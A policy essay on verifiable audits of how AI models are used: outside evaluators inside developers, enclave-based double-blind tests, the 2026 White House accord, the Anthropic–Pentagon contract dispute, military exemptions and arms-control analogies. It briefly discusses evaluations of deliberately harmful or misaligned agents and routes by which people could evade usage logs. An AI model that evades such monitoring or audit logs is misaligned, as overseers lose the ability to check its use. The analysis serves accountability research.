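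Developers who accept an audit also risk a bad result. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access five months later. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

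Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting its critics back. But neither finding led to a fine or a product ban, just as bad audits alone did not get Chinese companies delisted from American exchanges. The company might stop tolerating such reviews if a rule took a model off the market after a bad one.

### Tests in sealed hardware

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying data without seeing it, ran a first trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the design. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its secret ones, and the institute used five questions from a public biology dataset instead of a confidential test.

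1. Each side put its material on its own server, together with a mock version that had the same format but invented content.
2. A researcher wrote the test code using only the mock versions.
3. Both sides read the code, checked the enclave's attestation and signed their approval.
4. The two servers sent the real files, encrypted, to an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.
5. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down, which erased everything else.

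Creating and approving the computation, with everyone on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. People spent 96% of that time agreeing on what to run, and machines took the remaining 1 minute and 11 seconds. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the enclave at under 5%. However, the trial was very small, and the researcher could see the model's architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for a secret model. Large clusters of enclaves might also leak information through the timing of traffic between chips.

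The first repeat with real secrets came in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the model's weights, and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. The work again mainly required people's time. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff, and a philanthropic funder had supported the work for years.

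The result is an advance over 2024, though the stakes were modest. Flash-Lite is one of Google's small, inexpensive models, so a leak of its weights would have hurt Google much less than a leak of its best model's weights. The enclaves also ran in Google's own cloud, where Google could have attacked the hardware. Google had little reason to do so here, but a government with something to hide would have more.

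In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study ways to test AI systems when the model, the data or the questions must stay secret, including for national security reasons. The findings will feed into voluntary standards. The agreement doesn't oblige any developer to take part, but if a method is published, developers could no longer use the lack of an agreed method as an excuse.

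All three projects are about testing models. A double-blind test prevents the developer from seeing what somebody asked its model, while an audit of use requires a record of those questions. The technical parts would still carry over to an audit, since both need approved code to run on data that the other side can't see.

An earlier OpenMined project came closer to an audit of use. Beers and Toner recount that in 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers study which videos its algorithm had recommended. The researchers wrote code using mock data, Dailymotion approved it, and the code ran on the real records. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. But Dailymotion chose which records to upload and could refuse any question. Beers and Toner list protection against a company deleting logs or swapping models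 as a feature for future versions. They argue that privacy and trade secrets are no longer conclusive excuses for refusing researchers, and that the law should compel companies that still refuse.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have accepted much more scrutiny from human evaluators. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it states otherwise.

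In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can send its examiners away.

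OpenAI followed in mid-November, when it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers, early 2026 | Internal models and some non-public evidence | Choose which non-public evidence METR could disclose, without editorial control |
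| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, published 20 October | The internal version of the report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Employee-like access | Redact non-public information, but not veto the report |
| Four groups at OpenAI, from November | Whatever each group's scope covers | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

The terms in the first row come from Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. For the second row, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) add in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic used neither power, although METR made small changes after the company commented.

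Anthropic redacted nothing when it had a full veto and METR had read only one report, but it redacted a great deal after it gave up the veto and METR had seen much more. The two reviews covered different subjects, and research methods are more valuable to a rival than a discussion of whether models might misbehave. Still, we would expect this pattern given the security requirement. The six evaluators don't work for a competitor, so letting them see the material poses little risk to the company until they publish.

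METR kept the important right to disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. Its report also includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Like the numbered entries in the ministry's log, these disclosures make gaps visible. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay needs a similar safeguard, because findings about a model lose much of their value once the company has replaced the model.

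Readers still have to trust METR's conclusion, because they never see the evidence for it. METR now also works inside two rival companies, which helps it compare them, but each company has to trust it not to pass secrets to the other.

### The White House accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Duball gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Anthropic calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and Duball describe the main provisions. The table compares these with an audit of use.

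| The accord | A verifiable audit of use |
|---|---|
| "Robust internal controls" monitor the capabilities and alignment of models | A log records who gave each instruction, and an outside body holds the fingerprints |
| Oversight staff have the authority to stop models from hacking other systems | The rules also cover people who order a model to hack |
| An "independent external auditor" assesses whether the controls work | Outsiders can confirm the result without trusting the auditor |
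| A committee of the company's board reviews the reports | The result goes to a checking party outside the company |
| The commitments are voluntary, with no announced means of enforcement | An invalid or missing result has a consequence agreed beforehand |

The first two provisions treat the model as the source of danger, so an obedient model that helps an executive spy on a critic might pass every control.

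The external auditor provision is the most promising. A company could satisfy it with a verifiable audit, but it could also hire a firm to read its policies and interview the staff who apply them, which is much cheaper.

Under the accord, each company's reports go to a committee of its own board, so its rivals learn nothing from them. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), and a verifiable audit could help them do that if its result went to competitors.

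The Associated Press notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's new access, but it had already worked with METR for a year, and Amodei had promised stronger outside assessment before the signing. The accord probably did more to commit companies that had previously done less. The text also says that it may make sense to "codify these steps", which leaves room for a later law. The drafting of that law would be a good time for someone negotiating for audits of use to try to have them included, because officials will have to define "external auditor" anyway.

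### Pressure from Washington and the courts

The accord followed much harsher government intervention. In June 2026 an executive order created a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

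This makes refusal much more damaging for a developer, which is one of the two ways to make a deal possible in the bargaining model. In the previous section's cases, though, the threat worked best when the audited party knew what would lift it, and here developers know little about that. In early November The Information (2026) reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not explain how the framework operates. A developer in this position will cooperate when officials call, but it has little reason to build an expensive verifier that they might ignore. The pressure also focuses on models' capabilities before release, so even full compliance would produce more tests but no record of how the models are used.

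In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed clearer rules under which frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

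The accusation is partly plausible. Anthropic already hosts evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it little, while a smaller competitor would have to find staff and money. The compulsory wait is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would burden the leading company most, and Anthropic is near the front. Releasing FlashProve under a free licence also counts against the accusation, at least for proofs, since rivals can use the code without paying. Amodei could answer Sacks best by supporting a rule that would inconvenience Anthropic's own management, such as an audit of how they use the company's models.

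Rules that bind all developers would be easier to defend in court than a private arrangement. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

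Verifiable audits are best suited to proving to a rival that a company keeps a common rule, and the suit threatens that use. The proof is useful only if a common rule exists, and the plaintiffs object to having one. Cryptography could help with part of the problem by letting competitors exchange a yes or no instead of plans and prices, but it can't legalize an agreement to slow down. Auditing a rule against misuse, such as spying on critics, should carry much less legal risk than auditing a slowdown, because such a rule doesn't restrict what the companies sell.

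### Why people came before proofs

Secrecy alone doesn't explain why developers have preferred human evaluators. Six people with employee-like access see far more than a checking party that receives fingerprints and one line of output. If Anthropic can accept that much access, concerns about secrecy shouldn't stop it from accepting the more limited kind.

Part of the explanation is that developers and governments have asked questions that require judgment, such as whether a model's overall risk is low. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine the evidence. No program could settle whether the overall risk is low. Code could check a rule such as "nobody ran the model without its safeguards unless two people had approved", but the accord contains no such rule. People also notice problems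 that no rule covers.

The other part of the reason is that outside evaluators leave a company more control. A company with the right to redact sees the findings first and decides what to make public. A company that sends out fingerprints every hour gives up that choice in advance. It can also end a contract with evaluators, but it can't take back fingerprints it has already sent. This loss of control makes proofs valuable to the party doing the checking, and it is probably also why a cautious legal department would prefer evaluators.

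Immature technology is now a weaker excuse for not adopting cryptographic verification. Ammann and Dalrymple called cryptographic proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI and proposed a three-year public programme, at about $30 million, to build verification into chips. They doubted that companies would do this on their own, because much of the benefit would go to others. Those chips are still not available, but proving a sample of requests is now practical. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could prove a sample of 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes. Checking the proofs would take about 85 minutes at Pogorelec's reported 17 seconds per proof, and storing them would take 5.6 gigabytes.

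Several gaps remain. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's open Llama 4 Maverick model. FlashProve doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match, and its proofs don't identify who made the request.

Evaluators already inside a company could fill some of the gaps in the proofs by helping to write the rules, looking for machines that don't log anything, and investigating the entries that the code flags. With the hardware, the public would have to take less on trust from the evaluators. Developers have already accepted evaluators and begun to build the proofs, so combining the two would be a smaller step than starting either one was.

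### Who checks the executives

None of the arrangements described above includes an audit of how a developer's own leaders use its AI. In early 2026, METR examined AI agents at work inside four companies, but it looked for agents that might cause harm on purpose. An agent that faithfully carried out a harmful order from the chief executive would not count. The METR staff at Anthropic might come across such an order, though their published work concerns research speed and the risks of models. A company may have separately offered to have its leaders' use audited, in public or in private. In a serious offer, the company would name the people covered and give the fingerprints to someone those people can't dismiss.

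This ought to be one of the easier audits to accept. The company owns the records, so it doesn't need customers' consent and wouldn't break any promise of privacy. The log would also be small enough for code to check every entry and catch even a handful of improper orders. If twelve executives each made 200 requests a day, it would contain 216,000 entries after 90 days.

The remaining objections are legal exposure and the sensitivity of what executives discuss, including mergers, dismissals and legal advice. An enclave could check such records without showing them to anyone, but a court might later order the company to produce them. Executives could also avoid the log by asking an assistant to type the request or by having an engineer start an unlogged copy of the model. The company would therefore need a second log wherever it stores the model's weights, so that every loaded copy has to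 match a declared deployment.

The harder problem is finding someone inside the company who can insist on such an audit. Under the accord, reports go to a committee of the board, but at Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair of the board. The engineers who would build the log work for the people whose activity it would record. Governments could demand an audit from outside, but they buy the same models for their own officials, who would have to explain why they were exempt.

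## Military and intelligence use: exemptions and refusals

Officials who use AI for defence or intelligence seldom have to justify an exemption, because the main AI laws already give them one. None of these laws requires verifiable audits, but a future audit law would probably exempt the same systems.

### What the law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act (2024) does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. According to the act's preamble, a product sold for both exempt and ordinary purposes must still meet the rules, and a military system comes under them once somebody uses it for police work. But a security service that uses the same product for national security stays exempt. If the interior ministry in the earlier example shared its search system with a security service, the act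 would cover a detective's search but not an intelligence officer's, even if the two searches were identical. An official who wanted to read a journalist's messages could therefore avoid the act's rules by asking the security service to run the search.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) is a treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3, a state need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions, but the state can avoid the convention's means of checking that they do. The convention excludes defence without these conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

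In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI, assess its effects and keep people in charge of it. The memorandum excludes AI that serves as "a component of a national security system", a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. The Defense Department has its own rules, such as a 2023 directive that requires testing of autonomous weapons, but it is responsible for enforcing them itself.

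In all three cases, the exemption depends on the system's purpose, and the agency seeking the exemption is usually the first to decide what that purpose is.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

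Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law could not meet the second objection, which concerned gaps in the law. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department's main reason was that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said this repeatedly. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's behaviour in the middle of a war, and recalled its leaders saying that the department would have to call for permission if it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply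 Label* (2026) links this to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Commanders still have good reason to worry that a supplier might object during an operation.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling industry to supply the military. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

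### Two courts, two answers

The determination rested on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the label under the older law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. There was little evidence that the government really feared sabotage. Days before the label, Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on contract language. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

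On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the DC Circuit, upheld the label by two votes to one under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that it doesn't require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the ruling that what counts is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". (CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.) Anthropic trains each new version of Claude to refuse some tasks, and the judges reasoned that the department could not keep using an old version forever.

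The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement, and the DC judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But it doesn't explain the disagreement over free speech. Lin saw the department's action as punishment for criticism, while the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The majority relied on timing, as an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the department kept expanding its business with the company until the negotiations failed.

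Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had deceptive, deliberately subversive acts in mind, and that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the department's demands and risking the label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless that happens, the label under the 2018 law stands.

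### What a vendor can see on a classified network

Anthropic's two prohibitions were purely contractual. The company could not read the department's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had it. Software in the government version of Claude gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The department therefore already had some of the data that an audit of use would need.

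Other developers accepted the Department of War's terms. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as the only AI laboratory to refuse such terms.

The contracts still differ. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google's is more permissive than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of OpenAI's contract.

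| Company | Main limits on use | What the company can see or control after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the label | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | No access to prompts and no control over the deployed model |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, except intentional domestic surveillance and directing weapons where the rules require human control | Runs its own safety software in the cloud and has cleared staff involved |
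| Google | All lawful uses | Adjusts safety filters when the government asks and has no veto; the reported terms leave its view of prompts unclear |

The two clauses about Google's filters and veto come from a report that 9to5Google quotes. Google also says AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

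OpenAI says that running its models only in the cloud will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, partly with classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. If this works as described, OpenAI can monitor military use in a way Anthropic never could. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press.

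Even a diligent OpenAI would struggle to enforce the rule it agreed to, because the contract bars using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance. A classifier can detect that a prompt names an American, but evidence of the officer's intention and legal authority would be in other records. If OpenAI did find a violation, it could end the contract, but its cleared staff could hardly publish classified evidence. The public would have to take OpenAI's word that the department was complying, which falls some way short of a verifiable audit. The agreement also excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a separate contract. That keeps OpenAI's models away from the agencies best equipped for surveillance, but it also leaves OpenAI unable to monitor how those agencies use other models.

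In July, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) addressed misuse of AI tools and how much Congress and the public are told about their use.

### Refusing a veto and refusing an audit

This dispute isn't evidence that the Pentagon would refuse an audit, because nobody asked it to accept one. Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses, and the department objected to giving a supplier a veto. A court or congressional committee that examined the records afterwards would not have a veto. An audit would even suit the "all lawful uses" clause, because if the law is the only limit on how the military uses a model, knowing whether the military obeys the law matters more.

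The case is more discouraging for a developer that hopes to make an audit a condition of sale. The department was ready to ban a major supplier over two limits that the supplier had no technical means to enforce. The government also preferred to cut ties completely rather than conduct what the DC Circuit called "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by its contractors. A good log would have made that inquiry much easier, but the department showed no interest in conducting it.

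The 2018 law's definition of supply-chain risk also includes the danger that somebody may "extract data" from a system. A government lawyer could argue that a verifier does this when it sends fingerprints out of a classified network. The argument is weak, since nobody can recover the record from its fingerprint, but a developer would be risking its whole federal business. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, contends that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. An audit required by Congress would not depend on a supplier's willingness to take such risks.

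### How inspectors get into a military base

Arms control treaties have dealt with secret sites for much longer than AI laws have, and some do so without a blanket exemption.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse, even at a military base, but it can use "managed access" to hide or restrict sensitive things as long as it still helps to answer the inspectors' question. Under the convention's verification annex, the host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they pick at random. In exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. A host that closes something off must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way.

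The inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they can enter the site. That is not long for removing every trace of nerve agent from a building, but deleting a file takes seconds. Cryptographic commitments would help a great deal. If the checking party already holds fingerprints of the records from before its request, the host can use the delay to prepare a refusal but can't alter the records unnoticed.

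There is no public record of any state requesting a challenge inspection, so it is unknown how well managed access would work in a real confrontation. Even after the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain did not request one in Russia and instead asked the convention's inspectorate for technical help at home. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. AI audits should therefore run on a schedule rather than wait for an accusation.

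The 1998 American law that implements the convention lets the president deny any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States", an exclusion the convention doesn't contain. Denying a challenge inspection on this ground would break the convention. No challenge has tested the clause, but any other member that wants to keep inspectors out can cite it as a precedent. Negotiators of an AI agreement should read the other side's implementing law as carefully as the agreement.

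### Sites that the host chooses

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to make sure nobody diverts it to weapons. Most countries must open all their peaceful nuclear activities to it. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have no such duty, but each has volunteered some sites. President Lyndon Johnson made the American offer in 1967, when countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and spare American ones.

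The resulting agreement, in force since 1980, excludes facilities associated with "activities with direct national security significance". The US government lists the eligible sites and can remove any of them. The IAEA chooses which listed sites to inspect, and has chosen only a few out of a few hundred. It has little reason to choose more, because the United States is allowed to make nuclear weapons elsewhere, and counting fuel at a power station can't detect that. A later agreement, in force since 2009, repeats the exclusion and adds a right to managed access, so the government can either cover sensitive equipment or keep inspectors out.

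These inspections spread the burden more fairly and give inspectors practice at advanced plants. An AI audit limited to sites the government chooses could do the same, and developers might welcome officials sharing some of the inconvenience. But such an audit couldn't show that the government wasn't abusing AI elsewhere.

A country without nuclear weapons may take nuclear material out of inspection for a permitted military purpose, such as submarine fuel, but it must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity outside inspection. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. An AI agreement could likewise leave a military cluster's logs unread but require the host to declare the cluster's total computing power and report any machines that move in or out. The total would reveal little about operations, although a sudden increase might reveal one.

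### Cleared overseers and one-word answers

Police and immigration authorities fall just outside the AI Act's exemption. When they develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documents stay on their premises, and only regulators with the right security clearance may read them. A similar rule for intelligence agencies would let a domestic overseer see the records without showing them to foreigners or the public. But everyone else would have to trust the overseer, whom the audited government often appoints and pays.

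The remaining option is to release only a yes-or-no answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a host restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. Inspectors can then learn that a tank contains no sarin without learning what it does contain. Auditors could use code in a secure enclave to answer narrow questions about AI use in the same way, such as whether a system searched any member of parliament's messages without a warrant.

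Cleared overseers and cryptographic checks work well together. An overseer can judge questions that no program can settle, such as whether the surveillance was proportionate, and the checks make it harder for the overseer to ignore violations.

### What an exemption does to the chance of detection

Suppose a country has 100 AI sites, 15 of them exempt, and checks at the other 85 catch 90% of violations. If violations are spread evenly across all the sites, the overall detection rate is 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%. But an official planning an illegal search will choose an exempt site, where the rate is zero. A government could truthfully report the 76.5% rate to an audience that should be asking about the rate at exempt sites.

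| Arrangement | Average detection rate | Rate for a violator who chooses the site |
|---|---|---|
| 15 exempt sites, 90% elsewhere | 76.5% | 0% |
| 15 exempt sites, 99% elsewhere | 84.2% | 0% |
| 5 exempt sites, 90% elsewhere | 85.5% | 0% |
| A domestic overseer catches 40% at the 15 sites | 82.5% | 40% |
| The same overseer reports only half of what it catches | 79.5% | 20% |

Better technology at the ordinary sites and a shorter list of exemptions both raise the average detection rate, but neither deters a violator who can choose where to cheat. Even a mediocre overseer at the exempt sites would do far more to deter that violator. In the earlier bargaining illustration, an audit that leaked nothing had to catch at least 37% of cheating to deter it, so an overseer who caught 40% would be just good enough, provided they leaked very little. An overseer who withheld half the findings would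 fall well short.

The 40% chance of discovery is for a single check. If the overseer makes four independent checks in a year, it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.6^4) of discovering a violation that continues all year. The chance is lower if the overseer misses violations for a lasting reason, such as having no access to one of the networks, because repeat checks will then miss them too.

The zeros in the table slightly understate the risk of detection, since they assume that the violator can move the work without leaving a trace. An intelligence officer may have an exempt AI system but still need messages from an ordinary police database. If half of all violations required data from a site with full checks, and those checks detected the transfer 90% of the time, the violator's risk of being caught would rise from zero to 45%. Logging what crosses into the exempt network could therefore help about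 as much as the overseer does, without requiring the agency to show anyone what happens inside.

### The governments' case

A complete log of instructions to military AI would be among the most valuable things a spy could steal. It would show what a country was looking for, what it had found and what it had missed. Governments have often failed to protect less sensitive files. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Armed forces already keep logs, but an audit would require complete, uniform logs that outside code could read, and these would be more useful to a thief.

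Even a count of checked entries can reveal the pace of operations. Intelligence services also commonly share material with allies on condition that the recipient not pass it on without permission. Allies might share less if outsiders were going to run code on their material, however well the hardware was sealed.

War also leaves little time for procedure. Requiring a second officer to approve each sensitive request may be sensible in an interior ministry, but the delay may be deadly on a ship under missile attack. Officers who expect a review may also hesitate, which helps a rival whose officers face no review.

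There is also a democratic argument, since voters choose the people who direct the armed forces and have no such say over AI companies or international inspectors. The DC Circuit majority wrote that balancing the risks falls to the president and the secretary of war "in our Republic", as quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Many people who distrust the current office-holders would still prefer that principle to its alternatives.

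The most practical argument for exempting military sites is that demanding full coverage may produce none. In the bargaining model, inspecting a military site leaks so much information that the security requirement fails. If a government rejects the whole audit to protect 15 sites, the other 85 go unchecked too. The exemption would then be worth conceding, because many possible violators, such as local police forces and civilian ministries, have no exempt site to use.

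### Why the exempt uses matter most

These arguments justify excluding foreign inspectors from a military operations room, but they are much weaker against letting a cleared domestic overseer read the records later.

The exempt agencies also have the greatest capacity for abuse. They command armed force, hold intercepted messages, and can classify the evidence of their own misconduct. Audits of use are worth considering because someone might try to seize a state with obedient AI. That person would want the army's systems and the intelligence services' files far more than the tax office's chatbot, yet a full exemption would leave only civilian systems like the chatbot open to audit.

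American surveillance of communications suggests that a secret programme can be checked from the inside. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government collects the communications of foreigners abroad, and the FBI may search them for information about Americans under certain rules. Cleared Justice Department officials review records of these searches. In April 2022, the court that supervises the programme described widespread violations in an opinion that the government published in redacted form a year later. FBI staff had searched for people arrested in protests after the killing of George Floyd, and one batch of searches covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

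According to the intelligence director's annual figures, the FBI's searches for Americans then fell from almost 3 million in one year to about 119,000 in the next, after it changed its software and procedures. Some of the remaining searches may still have been improper, and the reviewers relied on the FBI's own records. But the overseers found serious abuse while most of the programme's secrets stayed protected.

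An overseer of this kind is only useful while it stays independent. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. These officials investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. A government that means to abuse its AI systems can also dismiss their auditors, which would bring the 40% in the table back to zero.

Commitments offer some protection against this. An exempt system could send a court and members of both parties on the legislature's intelligence committee one combined fingerprint of its records every hour, whether it was busy or idle. The fixed schedule would hide the pace of operations, and a later overseer could still check that nobody had rewritten the records after the dismissals.

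The audit could also treat military uses differently. Logs of combat abroad could stay closed for years, with only their cryptographic fingerprints held outside the agency. An overseer with security clearance could promptly check any exempt system that handles data about the country's own citizens. This boundary is imperfect because software that picks targets abroad can also pick them at home. But the agency would have to redirect the system to do so, and the log of its input data should show the change. Armed forces often say they don't spy on their own citizens, and if that is true, the overseer should have very few records to open.

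## Settling who builds and controls the verifier

An overseer who opens only a few sensitive records still depends on whoever builds the equipment that stores and checks the rest. The audited party fears that this equipment will spy on it, and the checking party fears that someone has rigged it to report that all is well. Two governments can therefore agree on an audit in principle and still each reject any equipment the other offers.

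Nuclear disarmament engineers know this problem well. They call the audited party the host. Certification is the host's check that a device will not reveal the host's secrets, and authentication is the inspectors' check that the device reports accurately. According to *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, authentication includes making sure the device has no hidden features that would let forbidden material pass.

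Either process is fairly easy on its own. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains that the difficulty arises because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. If the host examines it last, the inspectors will suspect tampering, and if the inspectors do, the host will suspect a bug. The host also demands total confidence, while the inspectors settle for "appropriate" confidence. This difference is less unfair than it sounds, because either side can veto the design and rival states usually inspect each other in turn.

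### A green light or a red light

Inspectors who want to confirm that a country is dismantling a nuclear warhead can't look inside, because the design is secret and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping others learn it. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead's radiation, compares the result with an agreed standard and shows only whether the warhead passed.

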